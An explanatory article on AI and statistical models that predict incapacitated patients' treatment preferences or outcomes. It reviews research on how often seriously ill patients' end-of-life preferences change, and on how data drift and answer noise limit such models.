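# When clinical models hold patients to their past values: drift in preferences and data over long illnesses

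## What clinical models say about a patient, and what can go out of date

Some clinical prediction models use a patient's records to estimate what will happen to the patient, such as the chance of dying within six months. Others, which are newer and still experimental, estimate what the patient would choose, for use when the patient is too ill to answer. Developers build both kinds from past records, which can be a poor guide during a long illness. Hospitals change how they treat people and what they record, and patients can change what they want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review which found that most patients keep the same end-of-life preferences, but about 30% change their minds unpredictably. A model can therefore present values a patient held years ago as current, which Ahmad (2025) called the "frozen self" problem in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates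 for End-of-Life Decision-Making*.

### Stephan's old posts

*Keeping the humans in the loop* (Cordeiro and Kirjanenko, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. Stephan, a middle-aged immigrant with diabetes, arrives at hospital with sepsis from a foot ulcer, so confused that he has lost much of his capacity to make decisions. His doctor, Marta, has started aggressive antibiotics and is considering amputation. She does not know whether that fits what Stephan wants, or what his family and his support worker, Emily, want for him. She is thinking of giving his emails and online posts to an AI system that would predict his choice.

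Stephan learned he had diabetes seventeen years ago, shortly after he immigrated, and raged about it online. He wrote that he would rather be dead than blind or immobile. Five years ago he abruptly stopped communicating online because the direction of online discussion made him anxious. He confided in Emily instead, and she became his guide to advances in vision treatment and prosthetics. Two years ago the birth of his first grandchild, Anya, gave him new purpose and joy.

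The posts contain nothing from those last five years, so a model trained on them would have plenty of material on him as a frightened, newly diagnosed man and none on him as a grandfather.

The case does not establish that Stephan would now accept amputation, and he could have come to accept it in more than one way. A preference here is what a patient would choose in a given medical situation, and values are the broader priorities behind that choice, such as independence, comfort or a longer life. Stephan may dread immobility as much as he did seventeen years ago. But if he has learned from Emily that people walk on prosthetic legs, amputation no longer means immobility to him, and the same value now leads to a different preference. Anya's birth could instead have changed his values, so that years with a grandchild now matter more to him than the use of his legs. Or he may still stand by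 all of his posts, despite their age. The posts look the same in all of these cases, so Marta can't tell from them which is true.

### Who decides when the patient cannot

Many patients are in Stephan's position. According to studies cited in Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack decision-making capacity when a key medical decision comes up, and among psychiatric inpatients the figure is around 40 to 45%. Someone else, called a surrogate and usually a relative, then has to decide. Some US states, including Michigan, have no law that automatically provides a surrogate. In *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation, researchers advise adults in Michigan to name a decision-maker while they can.

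They can do so in an advance directive, a document in which a person states treatment wishes, or says who should decide, for a time when they cannot. Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order of priority. If the patient expressed a wish beforehand, in a directive or in conversation, the surrogate should follow it. If not, the surrogate should work out what the patient would probably have wanted from the patient's values, past choices and remarks on related subjects. Both steps apply the standard of substituted judgment, which is to choose as the patient would have if able. The surrogate turns to the patient's best interests only when there is no evidence of what the patient would have wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, judging best interests traditionally means asking what a "reasonable" person would want.

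*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes substituted judgment as anchoring the decision in the preferences and values that patients held "when they were last autonomous". For Stephan, that was probably a few days ago, before the infection clouded his mind, and certainly not seventeen years ago, when he wrote his oldest posts. So a person can fully support deferring to the earlier, competent Stephan and still object to treating those posts as his view when he was last autonomous.

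In practice the surrogate often has little else to go on. Many patients never complete a directive, and those that exist are often vague or don't fit the decision at hand. Stephan seems to have no directive. Funer and Hempeler cite a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged their relatives' wishes in about a third of hypothetical scenarios. David Wendler, a philosopher who works on research ethics at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks even this overstates their accuracy. He pointed out on the geriatrics podcast GeriPal (2024) that such studies include cases clinicians would find easy, and that in hard cases accuracy falls close to chance. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study of decisions for patients with dementia, which found that surrogates' own values and assumptions about quality of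 life also seem to contribute to what they recommend.

Making decisions for a patient also harms some surrogates. Wendler cited data suggesting that a quarter to a third have symptoms of post-traumatic stress afterwards, sometimes for years.

### Models that predict a choice

Wendler and the ethicist Annette Rid proposed a statistical remedy, the patient preference predictor (PPP). Funer and Hempeler trace the idea to 2007 and the formal proposal to 2014. The PPP relies on correlations between treatment preferences and age, gender, education, religion, place of residence and similar facts. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public, recording these facts along with people's health, attitudes and experiences, and ask what each person would choose in a range of medical scenarios. They would then fit a model to the answers. When a patient loses capacity, staff would enter that patient's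 characteristics, and the model would estimate the probability that the patient would want a given treatment. Rid and Wendler suggested the result could serve only as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that holds unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default that is overridden only by compelling evidence that the prediction conflicts with the patient's values.

A PPP would not use Stephan's posts, so it could not treat his old words as his present views. But it would work from facts like his education and religion, which did not change when Anya was born, so its predictions could not reflect that anything had happened to him.

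Critics of the PPP had a different complaint, that a guess from group statistics does not respect the individual, however accurate it is. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing the personalised patient preference predictor (P4), the system Marta has in mind. A P4 would start from a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. Developers would then fine-tune it, or train it further, on material by or about one patient. That could include emails, blog posts, health records, transcripts of conversations with doctors, and answers to questionnaires about hypothetical treatments. After the patient loses capacity, relatives could add what they know. The P4 would then predict which treatment the patient would want, how the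 patient would want others to reach the decision, and how firmly the patient holds these preferences.

Earp and colleagues say that developers should comply if a patient has asked for some material to be left out, such as social media posts from more than a decade ago that no longer reflect the person. This would cover Stephan's old posts about his foot, but he never made such a request. To do so, he would have had to foresee, while healthy, that someone might one day consult them. Without a request, fine-tuning offers no protection by default. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, points out that fine-tuning strips away the date and setting of a remark, so a sentence from many years ago can carry the same weight as a recent one.

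### Models that predict an outcome

A risk model estimates only the probability of an event, not what the patient wants. Chen, Justice and Allen (2025), in *Prediction of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Outcomes for Arrest in Surgical Settings*, used data on 6,405 cardiac arrests around the time of surgery to predict, from information available before the operation, which patients would die after resuscitation and which would leave hospital for somewhere other than home. Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues (2026), in *Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence*, compared ways of predicting death within six months among older emergency patients. They tested an AI model, the "surprise question" (in which a physician considers whether the patient's death in that period would be a surprise), and a combination of the two.

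Such estimates matter here because they inform decisions that depend on the patient's preferences. Someone deciding whether to accept resuscitation will want to know the odds, but which odds matter depends on what that person values. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) warns that a favourable prediction can be a poor guide when the model emphasises an endpoint that the patient values less. Suppose a patient once wanted to live as long as possible and now wants, above all, to go home. In a model like that of Chen and colleagues, the risk of discharge to somewhere other than home now matters more to her than the risk of death. If her doctors keep quoting the survival figure, they are advising her according to her old priorities, even though the figure is accurate.

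### What goes out of date

A clinical model can go out of date when a patient's values change, when the relation between records and outcomes changes, or when the mix of patients changes. Let X stand for the inputs to a model, such as age and test results, and Y for the outcome it predicts. From past patients, the model learns an estimate of P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. P(X) is the distribution of inputs among those patients.

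Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a hospital opens a geriatric ward, and a model trained mostly on sixty-year-olds is now used mostly on eighty-year-olds, but a patient of any given age and condition faces the same risk as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X). For example, a new drug arrives, and patients with the same test results as last year's are now half as likely to die.

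Calibration and discrimination are two measures of a model's performance, and a model can do well on one but poorly on the other. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted 20% risk of death die. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Chen and colleagues report an area of 0.80 for death, which means that about 80% of the time, the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

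If the new drug halves every patient's risk, the model still ranks patients about as well as before, so its discrimination barely changes. But a patient with a predicted risk of 40% now faces a risk of 20%, and might refuse an operation because of that error.

Patients' preferences can also alter the data behind a risk model. *Validation and comparison of two prearrest prediction scores* (2026), a study of scores for survival after cardiac arrest in hospital, notes that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders are missing from the data because nobody tries to resuscitate them. They are presumably older and frailer than the rest, so the scores may overestimate survival. If more frail patients start to refuse resuscitation, the mix of patients who receive it will change, even if medical care stays the same.

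A single patient's change of mind is harder to fit into this scheme. Suppose a PPP assigns 100 patients the same 70% probability of refusing a treatment, and 70 of them would indeed refuse. Over the next year, ten of the refusers decide they would accept and ten of the accepters decide they would refuse, so the total is still 70. The model's calibration and discrimination are unchanged, but its likelier answer is now wrong for ten people for whom it used to be right. If attitudes shifted in one direction across the whole population, that would be ordinary concept drift, and an up-to-date survey could reveal it, but changes that cancel out don't affect the averages.

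A P4 makes predictions about one person. If Stephan's values have changed, that is concept drift, because the correct prediction from the same posts is now different. But nobody can check the prediction against an observed frequency of choices, because Stephan is the only person it applies to.

### The label, and how far the predictors have come

"Frozen self" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Ahmad uses it in a discussion of fairness over time for the error of "representing outdated values as current preferences". Other writers use the word "static". Earp and colleagues (2026) respond to a commentator, Bishop, who argues that a P4 projects forward from static data and so cannot accommodate a spiritual insight or the influence of family love. They reply that human surrogates also rely on static memories of old conversations and known habits. They add that a P4 could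 include data from the past weeks or months, when the surrogate may not have seen the patient, while a directive may be many years old.

That reply is fair but incomplete. Relatives and documents can also hold a patient to past values, but whether the model or the human is more current depends on where the patient has left evidence of what they value now. Stephan has left his in five years of conversation with Emily, which no corpus contains. For a patient who lives alone and writes long emails every night, the model could easily be more current.

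Marta's plan is still hypothetical. Ahmad, whose affiliations include Harborview Medical Center at UW Medicine, wrote in October 2025 that AI surrogates, his term for systems that infer an incapacitated patient's wishes, "have not yet been deployed in clinical practice" because of their ethical and technical limitations. He added that his paper did not advocate their use. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues reported that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. They cited a preliminary system that other researchers had built with somewhat different machine-learning methods. Its developers described its accuracy as on par with or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Wendler told GeriPal that a simple early version of the PPP had roughly matched surrogates even though it left out age. He expected a fuller version to do better, but said nobody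 would know "until somebody gives us $20 million to test it."

Other kinds of AI are further along and are already entering the care of seriously ill people. In October 2026, the National Academies' webinar series *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026) covered some of these tools, including systems that identify patients who could benefit from palliative care.

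## How often seriously ill patients change their treatment preferences

Whether Marta should worry about the age of Stephan's posts depends partly on how often people with serious illnesses change their minds about treatment. Researchers have studied this for more than thirty years, mostly by asking the same people the same questions more than once. Their findings range from "almost never" to "most of the time", and much of that spread comes from differences in how they asked and what they counted as a change.

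### Two reviews, two conclusions

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that tracked preferences over time. Twenty-four articles had enough data to calculate how many people kept the same preferences, or how many individual preferences stayed the same. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences were stable. The preferences of inpatients and seriously ill outpatients were generally more stable than those of older adults without a serious illness. The reviewers did not calculate an overall average, because the studies defined stability differently and waited different lengths of time before asking again.

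Eleven years later, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) came to the opposite view in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. They covered 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients with conditions such as advanced cancer, heart failure and kidney failure. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. Murali and colleagues concluded that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes written in advance.

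The reviews' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. At least half the patients changed their preferences in 10 of the 25 studies, and fewer than half did in the other 15. The reviews also used different criteria. Murali and colleagues counted a patient's preferences as unstable if they changed at any point in a study, and used the highest percentage when a study gave several. They included preferences about where to die, whereas Auriemma and colleagues left out studies that asked only about the place of care.

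Preferences about where to die seem to change a lot. *Where Do Cancer Patients in Receipt of Home-Based Palliative Care Prefer to Die* cites a study of patients with advanced heart failure in Singapore, *Instability in Preference for Place of Death* (Malhotra, Bundoc and colleagues, 2021), in which 66% changed their preferred place at least once. It also cites work by Neergaard and colleagues, who found that where patients would ideally like to die changed over time, while the place they preferred given their circumstances was more stable.

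Among the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, the share of patients who changed their preferences rose by about 7 percentage points with each extra round of questions (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). It did not detectably vary with the length of follow-up. They call this analysis exploratory, and it included only those 15 studies and tested each factor separately. Still, we would expect some increase, because each extra round gives researchers another chance to record a change.

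Suppose that patients either want resuscitation or don't, and that each has a 10% chance of switching between one interview and the next. With two interviews, researchers will see 10% of patients change. With seven, the most in any of the 25 studies, patients have six chances to switch, and 47% (1 − 0.9⁶) will do so at least once. But 63% will give the same answer at the last interview as at the first, because some of those who switch will later switch back.

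The 63% is the more useful number for anyone using an old record because it measures persistence, the probability that a patient still holds a preference recorded earlier. Murali and colleagues counted every patient who had ever changed, so their percentages exaggerate how often an old record would be wrong. A few of their studies also treated patients who dropped out as stable, which pushes the percentages down.

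One study has been cited as evidence both that preferences are stable and that they change. Campos and colleagues followed heart failure patients receiving palliative care at home. Murali and colleagues cite the study as finding that fewer than a quarter of patients changed their goals across two assessments over six years. A review of heart failure research, *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, describes the same study as showing "considerable shifts in preferences over time".

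### From one month to six years

The clearest short-term figures come from people close to death. *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2019) studied 104 patients at US cancer centres whose oncologists expected them to live six months or less. Interviewers asked each patient to choose between extending life as much as possible, even with more pain, and relieving pain as much as possible, even if that meant a shorter life. At the start, 53% chose longer life and 47% chose pain relief.

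A month later, 84 of the 104 patients (81%) gave the same answer. Over follow-up of up to three months, 71 (68%) never changed their answer. The 68% figure is probably too high for a full three months, because only 44 patients were still answering by then, and the researchers counted those who left earlier as stable if they had not yet switched.

The changes had no consistent direction. Of the 20 patients who switched in the first month, nine went one way and eleven the other. One patient chose comfort at the first interview, then alternated between longer life and comfort at the next three. Some of this switching may be noise in how people answer a forced choice. Even so, a doctor relying on that patient's first answer would have been wrong about their stated preference at the second and fourth interviews.

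*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (Etkind, Lovell and colleagues, 2020) followed 82 frail people in South London, with a median age of 84, who had recently needed urgent or hospital care. Participants rated six priorities from 0 (unimportant) to 4 (extremely important) at the start, after 12 weeks and after 24 weeks. The researchers called a rating stable if it changed by no more than one point.

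By that measure, the importance of extending life was stable in 61% of participants. The other priorities (quality of life, independence, comfort, supporting loved ones and staying out of hospital) were each stable in 80% or more. Extending life was therefore the least stable priority, yet it is often the one a doctor needs to know about before resuscitating or operating. Participants also disagreed most about this priority. Between 32% and 43% rated it important at any one time, and answers clustered at the two ends of the scale.

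The participants also picked their single most important priority, and 82% changed their answer at least once in six months. Their values may have been more stable than their answers. A woman who rates comfort, independence and her family at 4 out of 4 can name a different one each time without caring less about the others. A list of what matters to her would probably stay accurate for longer than a record of her top priority.

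Much longer studies have found far less change, though in healthier people. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, followed people in the Netherlands who already had an advance directive. The participants at the start were 4,463 members of Right to Die-NL, which campaigns for a self-chosen end of life, and 1,263 members of a Christian patients' association. They received a questionnaire every 18 months for six years. Those who had been through a life event since the previous questionnaire, such as an illness, a death in the family or the birth of a grandchild, said whether it had changed their preferences about the end of life. Each time, about 97 to 98% said their preferences were the same or stronger.

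If that held for everyone, Anya's birth would be a poor reason to doubt Stephan's posts. But the participants may have been more settled in their preferences than most people from the start. Only about 7% of Dutch people had a directive at all, and the participants had also joined an association with firm views on dying.

Jabbarian and colleagues compared what patients said on different dates. Van Wijmen and colleagues instead asked people whether their preferences had changed, which also made change easy to miss, because someone whose views have drifted slowly may not notice. There is a hint of this in their data. In each 18-month period, fewer than 2% of the Right to Die-NL members who had been through a life event said their preferences had changed, yet 6 to 10% altered their directive or drew up a new one. Some of them may only have wanted to name a different person to speak for them,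 so the gap doesn't prove that they had changed their minds.

*Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) used data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey of older people. Of the 5,646 participants who reported in two waves whether their living will asked doctors to limit treatment, 700 (12%) changed their answer. The researchers describe the period as eight years, but the waves they list run from 2012 to 2018. This measure, too, probably misses some changes, because someone who now wants every possible treatment but has not rewritten their living will would be counted as unchanged.

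A smaller Spanish study, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), put six illness scenarios to 85 primary care patients aged 65 or over, and again 18 months later. It reports that 86% did not change their preferences.

None of these long studies recruited people because they were seriously ill. Another study did, following 189 people aged 60 and over with advanced cancer, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, who lived at home. Interviewers saw them at least every four months for up to two years and asked whether they would accept very burdensome treatment for a chance to survive an imagined flare-up that would kill them without it. For 35% of participants, willingness rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. The share was 48% when they were asked about risking physical disability to avoid death, and 49% when they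 were asked about risking cognitive disability.

People whose health went up and down were more likely to waver in this way, but many people in stable health did too. The investigators took this as a sign that passing influences shape such answers, rather than the answers simply expressing stable core values. It also means a hospital can't rely on changes in a patient's health to decide when to ask again.

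This evidence comes from a fairly narrow group of people. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) mapped 39 studies of people aged about 60 and over. All but five studies came from North America or Europe, few participants were over 80, and in the 20 studies that recorded ethnicity, 89% of participants were white. More than half of the measurements concerned particular treatments, and only a handful concerned general goals. So researchers know more about how often people change their minds about treatments such as ventilators than about how often their underlying values change.

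### Steady averages, changing people

A population's preferences can stay the same while many of the people in it change theirs. In *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured both population and individual changes using the National Health and Aging Trends Study, a nationally representative US survey. In 2012 and again in 2018, older adults said whether they would accept life-prolonging treatment if they were seriously ill, at the end of life, and either in severe pain or severely disabled.

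Nationally, the share of people who would accept treatment barely changed between 2012 and 2018, going from 27.4% to 27.0% if they were in severe pain and from 15.8% to 15.7% if they were severely disabled.

The researchers also compared the answers of about 600 people who took part in both years. In the disability scenario, 86% gave the same answer twice. In the severe pain scenario, 76% did, so nearly a quarter reversed their answer about treatment while the national figure moved by less than half a percentage point.

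The national samples were much larger than this group and mostly contained different people, so the figures don't prove that the reversals exactly cancelled out. But they are close to the previous section's hypothetical case, in which 20 of 100 patients reversed their preferences and the total stayed the same.

People who had refused treatment in 2012 were more consistent than those who had accepted it. In the pain scenario, 86% of those who had refused did so again in 2018. Skolarus and colleagues' abstract doesn't give the matching figure for people who had accepted, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If about 27% of the group accepted treatment in 2012, as in the national sample, then overall agreement of 76% means that only about half of them accepted it again. The same calculation for the disability scenario gives a little over half.

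On these numbers, a recorded "no" to treatment predicts a patient's preference six years later much better than a recorded "yes". Some of the gap would appear even if people answered carelessly, because "no" is the more common answer. Auriemma and colleagues also found that preferences to forgo treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it. But among Jabbarian and colleagues' cancer patients, preferences for comfort were no more stable than preferences for longer life. Murali and colleagues cite a study of older adults with leukaemia in which patients who initially preferred less intensive treatment were more likely to change their goals.

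Everyone in the two-wave comparison had survived for six years. Many of those who became seriously ill after 2012 will have died before anyone could ask them again, and their later preferences matter most here. Interviews with 226 older people who already had advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease partly fill this gap. Over two years, the overall proportions who would accept treatment at a given risk of death or disability hardly changed. Willingness to undergo burdensome treatment, or to risk severe cognitive disability, to avoid death fell by a small but statistically significant amount.

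### What goes with a change of mind

Evidence that patients' treatment preferences change when their health does is mixed. Nine of the studies in Auriemma and colleagues' review examined this link and showed no consistent pattern. Lou and colleagues found that, among people whose living will had not limited treatment, the odds of adding a limit were nearly four times as high if their pain had got worse. People whose pain had got worse were also less likely to remove an existing limit.

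Findings on other measures of health are mixed. Murali and colleagues found two studies of well-being and preferred place of death. Patients with poor well-being were less likely to change their preference in one study, but more likely to switch to preferring an institution in the other. Two studies found that cancer patients changed their preferences more than people with other illnesses, but the comparison across all the good-quality studies did not confirm this. Stegmann, Brandenbarg and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer*, found more changes of goal in the late phase than in the early phase, but did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

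A hospital stay can change preferences temporarily. In one project, 401 people over 65 took part in three annual interviews about which life-sustaining treatments they would want in various illnesses. The 88 who spent more than 48 hours in hospital during the study had an extra interview about two weeks after going home. They wanted less treatment then than they had wanted before their stay, especially resuscitation and artificial feeding. By the next annual interview, several months later, their answers had almost returned to what they were before.

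The newest record may therefore not be the best one. A note written in the fortnight after discharge would be more recent than last year's interview but, for many of these people, a worse guide to what they would say in the spring. A hospital stay can also reinforce a preference instead of changing it. Several of the people Etkind and colleagues interviewed had been treated badly in hospital, which strengthened their existing wish to stay away.

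Understanding of prognosis looks at first like the best-supported driver of change. Of the four studies in Murali and colleagues' review that tested it, three found that patients with a mistaken view of their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences. One of these, *Instability in End-of-Life Care Preference Among Heart Failure Patients* (Malhotra, Hu and colleagues, 2020), found that such patients were more likely to move towards aggressive care. An obvious explanation is that people who expect to recover have more to learn, and may choose differently once they learn it.

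But one of the three, the study by Jabbarian and colleagues, has a fragile result. In the first month, 12.5% of patients who described themselves as terminally ill changed their preference, compared with 29% of the others. The odds ratio was 2.88, with a confidence interval from 1.001 to 8.3, which barely excludes 1, the value for no difference. The researchers tested eleven characteristics, and only this one was statistically significant. If none of the eleven had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 43% chance of at least one significant result.

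The evidence on mood is also thin. Murali and colleagues list one study linking hopelessness to a shift towards favouring quality of life, another linking depression to changes in an unspecified direction, and a third in which distressed patients were more likely to change where they wanted to die, either to home or to an institution. Distress might therefore be a reason to ask patients about their preferences again, but it wouldn't help predict their new answers.

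Researchers have measured the will to live, a related feeling, much more often than preferences. In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) asked cancer patients in palliative care to mark their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day. Murali and colleagues report that the patients' will to live fluctuated with their health and emotional state.

In *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (Julião, Antunes and colleagues, 2025), 107 inpatients in Portugal and Spain rated their will to live and their symptoms every day for 30 days. The will to live weakened as physical and psychological symptoms grew worse, with moderate correlations of just over 0.5. The researchers fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings. By this measure, 54% had a strong will to live throughout, 22% were losing it and 3% were gaining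 it. A straight line doesn't show daily swings, so a patient who alternates between despair and hope gets the same flat line as one who feels the same every day. The ratings also don't measure treatment preferences, because a patient can want very much to live and still refuse a ventilator.

Studies disagree about whether preferences are more stable among people who have done advance care planning, the process of discussing and recording wishes ahead of time. Auriemma and colleagues found that they were. In the later review, one study found that people with an existing plan were more likely to change where they wanted to die, another found no link, and three randomised trials found no significant effect. Perhaps people whose minds are already settled are more inclined to plan, and planning itself doesn't settle them. The evidence on age is also mixed. Lou and colleagues found that those who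 changed their preferences tended to be older, but none of the nine studies that Murali and colleagues examined for age found a link.

Etkind and colleagues interviewed 17 of their participants at length, up to three times each, about changes in their preferences. Preferences usually changed after participants gained a new awareness of their own health, and sometimes after a life event. Preferences that matched a person's values, such as a lifelong dislike of depending on others, seemed less likely to change. Participants were also poor at predicting whether their preferences would change. Some expected their preferences to last while their questionnaire answers kept changing, and others expected to change and didn't.

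### Projection bias

*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) describes projection bias as the tendency to exaggerate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present tastes. People usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. Murali and colleagues suggest that this bias helps explain why patients' earlier statements stop matching what they want.

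The simplest version can be written as a weighted average:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here c is an experience, such as being on dialysis, s is the state the person will be in when it happens, such as being used to dialysis, and s′ is her present state. The function u gives how good the experience really is for someone in a given state, and ũ is the person's prediction of that. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. At 0 she predicts perfectly, and at 1 she assumes she will feel about everything exactly as she does now.

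Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people who were not patients guessed that life on long-term dialysis would rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Patients on dialysis rated it 0.56. Suppose that someone who had no time to adapt to dialysis would rate it 0.22 (an invented figure). A healthy person with α = 0.5, who knows she would adapt but allows for only half of the adaptation, would then predict 0.39, halfway between 0.22 and 0.56.

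That study compared two different groups of people, who might have used the scale differently. Another study followed the same patients over time, asking them while they waited for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year ahead, with and without a transplant. Those who received one felt worse than they had predicted, and those who did not felt better than they had predicted.

The bias also applies to temporary states. In one experiment, office workers chose a snack to eat the following week, at a time just after lunch when they would be full. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 42% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. A patient who is sore and exhausted two weeks after leaving hospital may be making the same mistake when she turns down future treatment. That would fit the temporary dip after hospital stays.

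Projection bias can lead to preference changes in either direction over time. A healthy person who dreads disability may refuse treatments she would later accept, while someone who feels well may agree to treatments she would refuse once she was worn out. Preferences changed in different directions among Jabbarian and colleagues' patients, which is at least consistent with this.

Stephan's old posts about immobility were a prediction of this kind, and he may well have underestimated how far he could adapt. But the medical evidence for projection bias concerns how people expect a condition to feel, and treatment choices depend on other things too. Stephan could be wrong about how miserable life without a leg would be and still refuse the amputation because he doesn't want his family to have to look after him.

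## Telling a change of values from noise

A patient who accepts a ventilator in March and refuses one in June may have changed her mind. She may also have misunderstood the question in March, been half asleep in June, or been so unsure that she could have given either answer on any day. A study would record a change of preference in every case. Anyone deciding whether to trust an old record needs to know how many of the recorded changes are real.

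### How much change noise can produce

Suppose a patient's preference never changes, but each answer she gives about it has a 10% chance of being wrong. If interviewers ask her twice, her answers will disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If they ask seven times, her answers will all agree only if all are right or all are wrong, so the chance of at least one discrepancy is 1 − 0.9⁷ − 0.1⁷, or about 52%.

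A study that interviewed patients like her seven times would therefore record at least one change in more than half of them, even though their values had stayed the same. Murali and colleagues counted patients in this way, so noise probably inflates their figures, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. Three of the ten studies in which most patients changed had assessed them only twice, and random errors can't make two answers to a yes-or-no question disagree more than half the time.

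The time between answers also helps distinguish noise from real change. If nobody changes, any two answers from the same patient have an 18% chance of disagreeing, whether they are a day or six years apart, whereas if patients do switch, disagreement becomes more likely as the gap grows. In the previous section's example, where patients switched but never misreported, disagreement with the first answer rose from 10% at the second interview to 37% at the seventh.

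Asking patients twice, a short time apart, isn't enough to tell a change of values from noise. Among the American cancer patients who chose between longer life and pain relief, 19% gave a different answer a month later. A 10% error rate in each answer would produce nearly the same figure even if no patient had changed their mind.

### A ceiling on measured accuracy

Researchers can estimate the noise by asking the same people the same question again before much has had time to change. The consistency of the answers is called test–retest reliability. Van der Kluit, Dijkstra and de Rooij (2021), in *Reliability and validity of the Patient Benefit Assessment Scale*, did this with 53 patients aged 70 and over in a Dutch university hospital. An interviewer asked the patients to rate the importance of 21 possible goals for their hospital stay, such as less pain, better walking or living independently.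 One to three days later, usually the next day, an interviewer came back without warning and asked again.

The typical patient gave a different answer for four of the 21 goals, or 19%. The average weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.38. Some of the changes may have been real, because patients can receive a diagnosis or have a bad night during a day in hospital. The change of interviewer in 33 of the 53 retests may also have affected the answers. But few people change their goals much overnight, so a model trained on the first day's answers would be trained partly on noise.

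Noise of this kind limits how accurate a model can appear. Researchers score a preference predictor by comparing its predictions with what patients say they want. If patients misreport a yes-or-no preference 10% of the time, a model that always predicted the true preference would score only 90%. More generally, if a model is right about the true preference with probability a, and its errors are unrelated to the patients' errors, it will match their stated answers with probability

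0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.

A model that scored 74% would then be right 80% of the time. Surrogates matched their relatives' answers in about two-thirds of hypothetical scenarios. Corrected for the same error rate, they would have been right about 71% of the time, so noise in the patients' answers would explain only a little of their inaccuracy.

A patient's previous answer would match her next one 82% of the time. A model could predict her next answer more accurately than that because it draws on many of her answers instead of one, so higher accuracy would not by itself show that the model describes her values better than she can.

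### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how inconsistent people's choices were and how this affected models trained on them. They recruited 1,410 members of the public and reported results for the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which one in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including years on the waiting list, years of life they would gain, number of dependent children, drinking and criminal record.

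Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of the facts about them so that participants would not recognise a pair they had already seen. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and participants who completed all five took a little over eight days.

Response stability is the share of times a participant gave their more common answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose Patient A eight times would score 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. On average, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

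Model stability measures whether a participant seemed to be weighing the facts in the same way from one session to the next. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's choices in each session. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

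If two models agreed on 80% of the comparisons and chance agreement was 50%, model stability would be 0.6. Measured model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). This is a weak sign of real change, since steady noise would not increase with the time between sessions.

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both measures. Of these, 147 were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, and about 100 were stable on only one. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model fine-tuned on everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 did worse than the personal models for every group. Like the personal models, a P4 may predict better than a population model, but it could lose more accuracy when the person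 it describes is inconsistent.

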